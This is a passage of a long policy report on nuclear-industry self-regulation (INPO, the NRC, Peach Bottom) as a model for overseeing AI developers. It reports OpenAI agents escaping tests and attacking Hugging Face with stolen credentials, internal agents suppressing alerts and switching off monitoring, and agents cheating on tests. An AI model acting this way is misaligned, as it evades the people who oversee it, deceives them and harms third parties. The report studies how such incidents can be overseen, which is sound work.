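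Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than inspection. The main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. INPO also does this kind of work, but treats it as assistance and keeps it separate from its evaluations.

Many safety researchers said that the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must tell OpenAI before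 having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides could be right, because an assessor may have extensive access to one training run and still be unable to find out what worries the people who ran it.

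Those conversations matter because employees know where the problems are. Von Arx said that they "help you find your blind spots". An INPO inspector can watch a technician at work and ask why he skipped a step. An assessor who can speak only to people the company has chosen will mostly hear about problems the company already knows about. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in a collaboration with outsiders, and thezvi points out that this could discourage other employees from talking, whether or not the firings were justified.

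### How far this is from an INPO visit

Thezvi also observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. INPO spends most of an evaluation on such questions. Its inspectors assume the reactor's design is sound and examine how well people run it, while OpenAI's assessors mostly examine whether the model and its monitoring tools are sound.

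AI developers have good reason to examine the model first, because nobody can yet say with confidence what a new model will do, whereas engineers understand a reactor's physics. But questions about the model are hard to separate from questions about how the company operates. Even an accurate monitoring tool doesn't help if it flags an agent's behaviour at two in the morning and nobody is on duty to respond.

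Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to examine the whole company. They argue that risk comes from how models, computers and management interact, and that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. Auditors would look at decision records, information security and how a developer uses its models internally, and would interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. They think nobody can yet achieve the top two levels.

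Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, so that auditors do not go easy on a former or future employer. OpenAI's arrangements also include cooling-off periods. INPO, by contrast, deliberately borrows people from operators and sends them back. Auditors have to convince investors and the public, who will not trust someone about to return to the industry. Peers are there mainly to help the plant and then take home what they learn, and a long cooling-off period would prevent that.

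Independent evaluators do carry some knowledge from one company to another. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, both in partnership with the developer. METR's staff can therefore compare how two rivals work, which few people at either company can do. But METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). If METR recognises at Anthropic a mistake that it first saw at OpenAI, it may be free to say only that Anthropic should look again. After an evaluation, its researchers also return to an organisation that doesn't train frontier models, so they can't use what they learned to make their own training safer.

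### Keeping staff and secrets

Victor's well-paid permanent inspectors would ease developers' fear of losing staff and secrets. An inspector who stays in the job cannot take a rival's methods to a new employer. He can also be blunt, since he isn't hoping for a job with the company he is inspecting.

Developers are still likely to be nervous. According to CNA, Reuters has reported that AI companies worry that even evaluators from independent organisations will take proprietary information to their competitors. A permanent inspector who visits every developer would know more secrets than any single engineer on loan. If he left, he would be very valuable to whichever company hired him, and a nonprofit would struggle to match the offer. Victor's plan would probably need a cooling-off period as well as high pay.

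Permanent inspectors would also lose touch with the work. Someone who left a nuclear plant five years ago still knows roughly how one runs, but an engineer who left an AI developer two years ago may never have supervised thousands of agents at once, the situation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. INPO's use of loaned staff keeps its teams up to date without anyone having to plan for it.

Developers could get some of the benefit of peer inspection by limiting what the peers look at. Most of what a developer wants to hide concerns how it trains its models. An engineer from Google could check how Anthropic isolates its hacking tests from the internet, who receives an alarm and how quickly someone can stop an agent, without learning anything about training. The engineer would learn ways to make Google's tests safer, but nothing that would improve its products. INPO sends small teams of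 specialists to look at a single subject, such as generators or fuel, and AI developers could begin with similar visits.

Such visits would miss problems that come from training itself. Permanent inspectors working under stricter secrecy could handle those. A mixed team would be more complicated to run than either Victor's consortium or INPO, but it would ask developers to share only what they can safely share.

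### Whether AI has written criteria

A visiting engineer needs a standard to judge the company against. INPO's inspectors use performance objectives and criteria, which INPO develops with the industry and WANO and publishes to its members. AI has a growing number of documents about evaluation, but most of them explain how to evaluate rather than what standard a company should meet.

In May 2026, OpenAI recommended ways to design tests that measure a model properly in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. In September, it named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including giving the developer time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). An industry report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025) sorts outside assessments by purpose. In some, outsiders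 use their own methods to check a developer's claims, and in others they do work that the developer lacks the staff for. Evaluators also have their own standard, AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and says it follows it in every assessment.

These documents are useful, and INPO needs rules for its inspectors too. But a developer could read all of them and still not know how to isolate a test or who should be able to halt a training run. METR's guidance on judging whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught comes closer, because it gives assessors a question to ask about the company as well as the model.

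The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on common criteria in six domains, including risk assessment and governance, and the institute publishes the grades. Anthropic came first overall, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. But the index's reviewers judge companies from outside, whereas an INPO team can observe a plant's safety practices directly. Anthropic's lead rests partly on its relatively strong transparency, and how open a company is about its safety practices may not match how good they are.

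The first criteria for developers would not be especially hard to write. One might be that before any test of hacking ability, someone who did not build the test confirms that the test cannot reach outside computers. Another might be that an employee who receives an alarm about an agent can stop it without asking a manager. An engineer from another company could check the first by watching a test being set up and the second by triggering a false alarm, each within a day. Neither criterion depends on how the model works, so both would still apply to the next generation of models.

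Harder criteria would have to wait, because experts do not agree on what good practice is. INPO can describe a well-run maintenance shop, but nobody can specify how much testing makes a model safe to release. INPO did not start with settled methods either, and its first inspections in 1980 were trials. OpenAI likewise calls its November agreements a pilot and says it will share what it learns.

So far, though, OpenAI has negotiated separate terms with each assessor, and other developers will presumably negotiate theirs. INPO judges every plant by the same criteria, so it can tell a chief executive that his plant is worse than the others. An assessor who spent four months at OpenAI and four at Anthropic on different terms might find serious faults at both without being able to say which company was doing worse.

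## What confidentiality protects and what it hides

When INPO tells a chief executive that his plant is worse than the others, almost nobody outside the industry finds out. INPO argues that people speak more frankly in private. Someone who lives near the plant might answer that he has the best reason to know.

### Who may read INPO's reports

The operator's chief executive and the mutual insurer see a plant's evaluation report, but other operators do not. Event reports go to every operator. According to *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, INPO also sent event reports to some other companies in the nuclear industry and to the NRC. All of them had to agree not to pass the reports on without INPO's consent.

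| Document | Other operators | The NRC | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO's evaluation of a plant | No | Its staff may read it | No |
| INPO's event report | Yes | Yes, in confidence | No |
| Licensee Event Report, which the operator writes for the NRC | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the NRC's agreement with INPO, NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations but not publish them. An NRC inspector typically reads the final report, compares it with the agency's own view of the plant, and looks for anything serious enough to follow up. In his published report, the inspector notes that he has done this but doesn't repeat what INPO found, so the plant's neighbours don't learn INPO's verdict. If INPO's report alerts him to a hazard, however, the NRC can investigate it and publish its own findings.

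### Critical Mass v. NRC

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for a series of INPO's event reports, not its evaluations. It filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for records. The NRC refused under the act's fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

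At the time, courts decided what was confidential using a test from a 1974 case about national park concessions. An agency could withhold information if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to get in future, or would seriously harm the supplying company's competitive position. The NRC relied on the first ground, saying that publication would make INPO's reports less useful.

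That proved hard to show. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) recounts that a trial judge accepted the argument in 1986, but an appeals panel sent the case back the following year and asked for evidence of exactly how the reports would get worse. The trial judge ruled for the NRC again in 1990, but a second panel also found the evidence insufficient.

The full appeals court reheard the case and, in August 1992, changed the rule by seven votes to four. The 1974 test still applied to information a company had to give the government. But information a company gave voluntarily was now confidential if the company "would not customarily" release it to the public. INPO did not customarily release its event reports, so the NRC could withhold them. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

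Under this rule a company can make information confidential by habitually keeping it secret. The NRC had the legal power to demand such information from operators, but because it let them provide it voluntarily, the more protective of the two rules applied. The court did not define "voluntary" or "required", as the U.S. Department of Justice noted, so companies and agencies had some room to argue about which rule applied.

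In 2019 the Supreme Court made the distinction much less important. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much money individual shops received from food stamps. The court held that an agency can withhold confidential commercial information without showing that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. Such information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether that assurance is necessary.

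INPO's reports would easily meet that standard. More important for AI developers, a report that federal law forced them to file might also stay secret if they normally kept such information private and the agency promised to do the same. A 2016 amendment to the act does require agencies to foresee some harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, but judges have disagreed about what counts as harm to commercial information.

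### Whether secrecy makes people candid

The D.C. Circuit accepted that INPO's event reports depend on candid comments from plant employees. This is plausible. A technician may admit in private that he skipped a check because his supervisor was in a hurry, but he is less likely to say so if his neighbours or a lawyer might read his account.

The case does not prove that publication would spoil the reports, though. INPO and the NRC never persuaded an appeals panel that it would, and they won because the full court stopped requiring them to. They may still have been right, since it is very hard to produce evidence of what people would have left out.

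Aviation partly tests how much confidentiality people need to report mistakes candidly. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes the names and publishes many of the accounts. Reporting also protects them from penalties for most unintentional violations. So people will describe their errors in public if they can't be identified and don't expect punishment. Technicians may need only these two protections to speak candidly.

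Companies are harder to disguise than individuals. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but there are only five or six leading American AI developers. If an institute published an anonymous account of hundreds of agents attacking a company that hosts AI models, readers would know it was about OpenAI.

The developers' behaviour in 2026 offers some support for INPO's argument. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Companies evidently hesitate to tell the public about such incidents. But some of the delay occurred because they had not noticed the incidents, and we do not know whether they would have told their rivals any sooner.

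The need for candour also justifies confidentiality much better for early guesses about an incident than for finished accounts, though INPO keeps both confidential. An engineer's guess about the cause after two days may be wrong and may unfairly blame a colleague. If he has to defend it in public, he will probably keep it to himself. A finished account a year later, which other companies have already acted on, carries less of that risk.

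### What the public cannot check

Outsiders can check the number of emergency shutdowns in public records, but they have to take INPO's word that fewer plants now receive poor grades. INPO itself wrote the fullest public account of its work, for the NRC's national report.

Critics also complain that a regulator can avoid scrutiny by relying on reviews that nobody else may read. In the mid-1990s the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself. Its report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* counted 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made but the NRC had not verified. It also cited a finding by Congress's auditors that operators were the first to identify all 16 significant events the NRC reported for 1993.

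An operator is likely to notice trouble at its own plant before the regulator does, so the 16 events are weak evidence of a lazy regulator. The 389 unverified improvements are stronger evidence. POGO could count them because it worked from the NRC's own documents. Nobody could write a similar report about whether INPO checks that plants have fixed the weaknesses it finds.

The Brunswick power failure shows how INPO's confidentiality can reduce what the NRC tells the public. The NRC's staff dropped their warning because INPO had already sent one. Operators lost nothing, but the NRC's notice would have been public and INPO's report was not, so it was harder for citizens to find out what the industry had learned from Brunswick. They also cannot judge whether the NRC was right that INPO's report made a public notice unnecessary.

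INPO's supporters can fairly reply that its reports come on top of what operators must disclose anyway. Operators have to tell the NRC about the most urgent events within hours, and the agency posts these notifications online. Operators normally have 60 days to file a Licensee Event Report, which is also public. The NRC also publishes its inspection findings. A journalist can therefore find out that a plant lost two pumps, when it happened and what the operator says went wrong.

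Confidentiality mainly hides judgments: how the plant compares with others, what the inspectors suspect but cannot prove, and which managers seem to be the problem. It also hides mistakes too small to meet the NRC's threshold. INPO cannot hide serious events, but confidentiality still hides a lot, particularly the comparison with other plants, which is probably what a neighbour would most like to see.

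AI developers would be copying only the confidential part unless the law also made them report the basic facts in public.

### What AI developers have to report

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires developers to report certain incidents to a government.

| Law | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law; a yearly summary, without names, begins in 2027 |
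| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | Reports go to the state, and developers need not publish them |
| The EU's AI Act, whose duties for the most capable general models began in August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Reports go to the EU's AI Office, which must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

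All three laws require companies to report to a government, but none requires them to publish the reports. They do require developers to publish other things. California's act, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Unlike a Licensee Event Report, though, a framework describes what a company intends to do rather than what went wrong.

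California's definition is also narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of one, only if someone is killed or injured as a result. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", roughly a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

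The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under the act. It might fall into the fourth category, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute almost every part of that definition. An agent that tried to leave a test and failed would be even less likely to count, whereas nuclear operators' reports to the NRC include many near misses. These laws will produce reports of accidents, and perhaps of a few of the warnings that come before them.

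Removing the names from California's summary will not achieve much either, since any summary detailed enough to be useful will often identify the company.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Much of the information about what goes wrong at an AI developer might meet that definition, although little about the problems at Brunswick would have.

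Suppose a company finds that its agents cheat on tests because of a flaw in how it rewards them during training. Correcting the flaw makes the agents more honest. It probably also makes them more useful, because they now do the work that customers ask for. A rival would pay for that correction, so the safety lesson is also a commercial secret. The company cannot remove the secret from its report without removing the lesson.

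The developer could still share the test that revealed the cheating and leave its rivals to find their own correction. Or it might agree to share the correction after six months, when the correction's commercial value would have fallen. Both arrangements are worse for safety than sharing the correction immediately, but much better than sharing nothing.

Other details need protection because criminals could use them. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Publishing that flaw before Hugging Face repaired it would have invited further attacks. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker about such a flaw before they tell the public.

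A trick that defeats a model's safeguards calls for more caution, because it may work on several companies' models and each company has to fix its own. This is probably the best argument for a confidential exchange between AI developers, but this reason for secrecy no longer applies once every company has fixed its models.

Companies may claim confidentiality for longer than is justified. In 2002 Congress exempted certain information about critical infrastructure from public-records requests. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security* reports that public-interest groups thought the existing exemptions were enough and feared the new one would cover information that the public could previously obtain. An exemption for AI safety information would carry the same risk. A company embarrassed by a badly designed test could easily describe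 the details as a security matter to avoid disclosing them.

### Whether rivals may cooperate at all

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Judges condemn price-fixing regardless of its benefits, but when competitors exchange information, they normally weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A court seems unlikely to object to a notice advising rivals to check whether their hacking tests can reach the internet, because it has an obvious benefit and reveals nothing about prices, customers or release dates.

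Agreeing to delay releases carries much more antitrust risk than sharing safety lessons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because antitrust law presumes that competition is good and companies cannot justify restraining it by claiming that it is dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. Peer reviews before release, of the kind Musk wants, fall somewhere between sharing lessons and agreeing to delay, and would be riskier if a reviewer could block a rival's model.

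The government has eased companies' antitrust concerns about sharing security information before. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, an energy research body, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then gave companies an explicit antitrust exemption for exchanging signs of cyber threats and ways to defend against them.

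That exemption would cover some of what AI developers need to tell each other, such as the method an agent used to break into a server, but probably not an account of how a company's staff misjudged a test. The exemption has also become less dependable, because Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November, at first for only a few months. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described arrangements they would normally not challenge.

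The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. The proposal showed official approval, but a plan cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law, and private companies as well as the government can bring antitrust suits. Trout's law would settle the antitrust question by giving an insurers' mutual the government's approval. Reuters reports that some legislators have proposed requiring independent security audits. Audits would raise fewer antitrust problems because each developer would deal with its auditor rather than its rivals, but they would not by themselves pass warnings between developers.

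Developers don't need to wait for Congress to reduce their antitrust risk. Under a 1993 law, companies can notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a joint research venture, which can include exchanging and analysing research information. If they then lose an antitrust suit over the venture, they face only ordinary damages instead of triple damages. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a letter like the one from 2000. Antitrust law probably shouldn't stop them from running an exchange limited to event reports, though they would need careful legal advice.

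### Where the figure of 80 incidents came from

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was "only one of 80 known incidents", and many reports repeated the number.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

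Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the figure of 80, and it does not mean 80 cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) makes the same point. The complaint paraphrases the admission, so "lost control" may be the state's phrase. Some of the cases could be as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, while in others an agent may only have visited a website it was supposed to avoid.

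The number shows that OpenAI had a list, or could make one, that other developers had not seen in full. It took a state investigation to reveal even the list's length. The attorney general's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the office, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI company had identified.

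### When a record becomes evidence against its author

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models, and that the testing was a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

The state uses OpenAI's own words to support its claims. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. It also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Florida had done something similar in June, when its complaint about ChatGPT quoted OpenAI's admission that an earlier model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to PPC Land's *florida sues openai and sam altman over chatgpt public safety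 risks*.

On 16 September OpenAI promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", and two months later it was in court. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that their client should write down and publish less.

But the state also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. It compares OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards with what was happening inside the company. A company that had never claimed its tests were secure would have given the state less to use against it, however many incidents it disclosed. The suit therefore gives developers reasons both to conceal failures and to disclose them, and we cannot tell which lesson they will draw.

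OpenAI would probably have faced questions even if it had disclosed less, because Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew it was responsible. In August the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena over the attack (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The Iowa Attorney General described a coalition of states that demanded more openness from the company. In September California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

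The FTC confirmed that month that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have caused it, but an investigation can still make a company more guarded. The FTC enforces both consumer-protection and antitrust law, so developers setting up an exchange would need the goodwill of an agency that might also want to read what they exchanged.

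A private institute would not keep these records out of court. The *Critical Mass* decision lets an agency refuse a request from the public, but it gives a company no grounds to refuse a subpoena, and a judge can order disclosure even if companies have promised each other confidentiality.

The institute's warnings could also become evidence against the companies that receive them. California's Attorney General argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. If Anthropic had sent OpenAI a notice about badly isolated tests in June and OpenAI had done nothing, that notice would have been the state's best evidence. This risk gives companies a strong reason to act on every warning, but it also gives cynical ones a reason to avoid receiving any.

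The fines alone should not worry a large developer. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint, the total would be $400,000. The total would be far larger if the court instead counted, for instance, each person whom a statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and wants a judge to order changes in how it tests models, and either could cost much more.

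Congress could keep some of what AI developers write about their incidents out of court. Hospitals worried that studies of their own mistakes would be used against them, and since 2005 a federal law has kept the analyses they prepare for patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits. The law does not protect the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still use it to prove what happened. An equivalent law for AI would leave the logs of what an agent did open to courts and regulators, but protect what engineers later wrote to an institute about why the agent did it.

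Under such a law, a company in Hugging Face's position would have to work out for itself, from an enormous quantity of logs, what OpenAI's engineers had already explained to their competitors. Developers would also be tempted to send every awkward document to the institute to protect it. The hospital law tries to prevent this by not protecting records that exist separately from the safety system, and a law for AI would need the same exclusion. The AI law would be easier to defend if developers also had to publish a short factual report of each incident, as nuclear operators do.

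## How companies that lag are made to improve

INPO cannot fine a member or close a plant. When an operator ignores its findings, INPO can embarrass the operator's chief executive, complain to the board, or suspend the operator's membership, and a suspended operator could lose its insurance. If none of that works, the NRC can shut the plant down. The argument for copying INPO depends on this pressure working on the worst companies.

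### What INPO can do to a member

INPO begins by paying a weak plant more attention. According to its chapter in the NRC's national report, a plant that runs well has only routine contact with INPO between inspections, while one with larger gaps in performance needs a detailed improvement plan. If INPO thinks a plant poses a higher risk to the industry, it draws up a recovery plan with help from other operators. INPO staff then spend more time watching work at the plant and talking to its managers, and INPO's senior leaders review some plants several times a month.

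INPO also relies on embarrassment. Rees described an annual conference at which INPO's president showed the chief executives each company's latest grades, by name. An executive with a bad grade had to sit among people who believed that an accident at his plant could close theirs. INPO still holds a yearly conference for chief executives, and says its evaluations prompt "peer-to-peer accountability". Because the evaluations themselves stay private, other executives may know that a plant did badly without knowing why.

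INPO has a written policy for members that ignore the institute, can't or won't fix a serious safety problem, perform badly for a long time, or lose their training accreditation. INPO's chief executive first talks to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the member's board, which can dismiss that executive. If the member still does not respond, INPO may suspend its membership.

Suspension from INPO threatens an operator's insurance. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual that sells operators this kind of cover, accepts only INPO members, so a suspended operator would have to find another insurer willing to cover its plant despite the suspension.

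The insurer can also act much earlier. It raises the premium after a poor evaluation, and it searches INPO's reports for problems that could affect whether a plant is insurable.

Every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant has remained a member throughout, which suggests that INPO has never carried out its threat to suspend one, perhaps because it has never needed to. But suspending a member would also cut INPO off from the plant that most needed inspecting, so a stubborn operator might guess that INPO would hesitate.

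### Who pays for another operator's accident

American law also makes operators pay for accidents at one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress renewed in 2024 until 2065, people harmed by a nuclear accident claim against the plant's operator without having to prove that it was at fault. The NRC's national report lists the current sums for one accident.

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
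|---|---|---|
| Private liability insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Shared pool, if damages exceed that insurance | The operators of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158.021 million per reactor | $15.012 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent, if a court finds that the money above may not be enough | The same operators, up to $7.901 million per reactor | $751 million |
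| Total | | $16.263 billion |

A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant, payable in yearly instalments. The yearly limit in the NRC's report is $7.901 million per reactor, which would spread the main payment over 20 years. However, the surcharge is the same amount, so the yearly figure may be a mistake.

These payments give every operator a financial stake in how safely the others work, and a company can calculate them in advance, which it can't do with damage to the industry's reputation. But operators owe nothing until damages exceed $500 million, which weakens the incentive. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. Under the act today, the other operators would owe nothing for an accident with claims of that size. Insured losses and expenses from all alleged nuclear incidents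 since 1957 come to about $507 million, barely more than the private insurance for one accident.

The pool also charges the same for every reactor, however well its operator runs it. Operators pay nothing beyond the $16.263 billion, after which Congress would decide whether to provide more. Kierans and colleagues point out that an accident can do more harm than the liability limit covers. The public therefore carries part of the risk of the worst accidents, and operators have less reason to prevent them than if they had to pay for all the damage.

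### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's influence came at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO told the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, that the plant was in trouble more than two years before the NRC closed it. TMI-Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by a group critical of the nuclear industry, quotes several of INPO's warnings.

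In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" and said the problems were longstanding. A year later its inspectors listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to John Everett, who was responsible for the problem as the company's chairman and chief executive. Pate said standards at the plant were "unacceptably low" and would not improve until Everett personally told his organisation that it had to change.

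The NRC had also noticed trouble, but its response was inconsistent. From 1983 to 1987 the company incurred $485,000 in penalties, all for failures to follow procedures. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency cited no violation. In June 1986 its annual report praised the operators' qualifications and their "positive attitude" towards safety. The same month it fined the company $200,000 over the handling of control rods, and a senior official complained of "a general complacent attitude".

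On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games, and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls.

Even then the company was slow to change. INPO returned in October 1987 and found "little clearly demonstrable action" to hold senior managers accountable. The plant had struggled to control its drawings since 1980, and in one control room 22 of the 23 drawings that inspectors checked were out of date. The company announced a reorganisation that month, but in January 1988 Pate strongly criticised the plan because it left mostly the same managers in the most important jobs, where they had been ineffective for years. INPO called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

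John Austin, the company's president, resigned on 3 February, and Everett retired on 13 April. TMI-Alert attributes Everett's retirement directly to INPO's criticism, and says Austin resigned after INPO's report came out.

### Why the second warning worked

Pate's 1986 letter apparently changed little at Peach Bottom, and the plant ran for another 14 months. After his 1988 criticism, the company's two most senior executives were gone in about three months.

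One difference was that the shutdown was now expensive for the company, which said in August 1988 that it had cost more than $90 million. Replacement electricity cost an extra $5 million a month, and Pennsylvania's utility commission had ordered the company to cut its rates by $37 million a year until the plant restarted. The fine that the NRC proposed that August was only $1.25 million.

The company also needed the NRC's permission to restart. In October 1987 the agency had put off reviewing the company's reorganisation plan because the plan did not deal with weaknesses in corporate management. When Pate made the same objection in January, the company could expect the plant to stay closed as long as those managers remained. INPO's criticism had also become public, so shareholders and politicians could see what the industry thought of the company's leaders.

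The case therefore gives little support to the idea that private pressure is enough on its own. INPO identified the decline early and told the right person, who could ignore the warning until the NRC acted. The NRC's ordinary fines had not worked either. The company began to change when it could no longer run the plant.

INPO may still have made a difference after the shutdown. Pate said plainly that the same managers would fail again, which a government agency might find awkward to say about people who had broken no rule. But the NRC might have got the same managers to leave by continuing to refuse a restart. In September 1988, five months after Everett left, the NRC's chairman told the company's new leaders that he was nowhere near ready to authorise a restart.

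One case can't show how often INPO succeeds. If a plant improves after a private letter, outsiders probably never hear about the letter, so failures are likely to be overrepresented among the known cases. But INPO exists to handle cases like Peach Bottom. The operator was plainly among the worst, its problems were obvious to a visitor, and the industry had good reason to want them fixed.

### How far the NRC relies on INPO now

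At Peach Bottom, INPO understood the problem first, but the NRC had the power to shut down the plant. In 2026 the NRC is relying more on the industry's ability to regulate itself.

The NRC already uses INPO's operating data and relies on INPO's accreditation of training. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho that the NRC had "delegated some of its regulatory authority" over training. At the White House's direction, the NRC is now cutting resources for oversight and putting more into licensing. Ho Nieh, who has cited the industry's safety culture to justify fewer inspections, credits INPO with today's high levels of safety and reliability.

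Morris calls INPO and the NRC complementary, and INPO says that it does not replace the NRC. The Peach Bottom case gives some support for trusting INPO to do more of the inspecting, because INPO recognised the plant's decline while the NRC was still giving inconsistent messages about it. If the NRC removed only inspections that repeated INPO's work, it might miss few problems.

But an operator may take INPO less seriously if it thinks the NRC is unlikely to follow up. The NRC could still close a plant, but it would have fewer staff of its own to judge when it should. If it relied instead on INPO's evaluations, which it already reads, it would depend on INPO both to find problems and to describe them bluntly enough for a regulator to act.

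POGO complained in the 1990s that the NRC was leaving the industry to regulate itself, and the complaint would be stronger after a cut in inspections. The public would also find it harder to judge how plants were doing. According to TMI-Alert, in September 1988 Pennsylvania's government ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release their files on the closed Peach Bottom plant, after failing for months to persuade the company to provide the information. The company appealed. People who live near a running plant have little hope of learning what INPO knows about it if a state government cannot easily get that information about a closed one.

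### Insurance for AI developers

An insurer can put pressure on a nuclear operator because the operator must carry insurance. A large AI developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can decline the policy and pay for any damage itself. Trout's proposal would change this by requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, so the insurer's power would come from the government, as it does in the nuclear industry.

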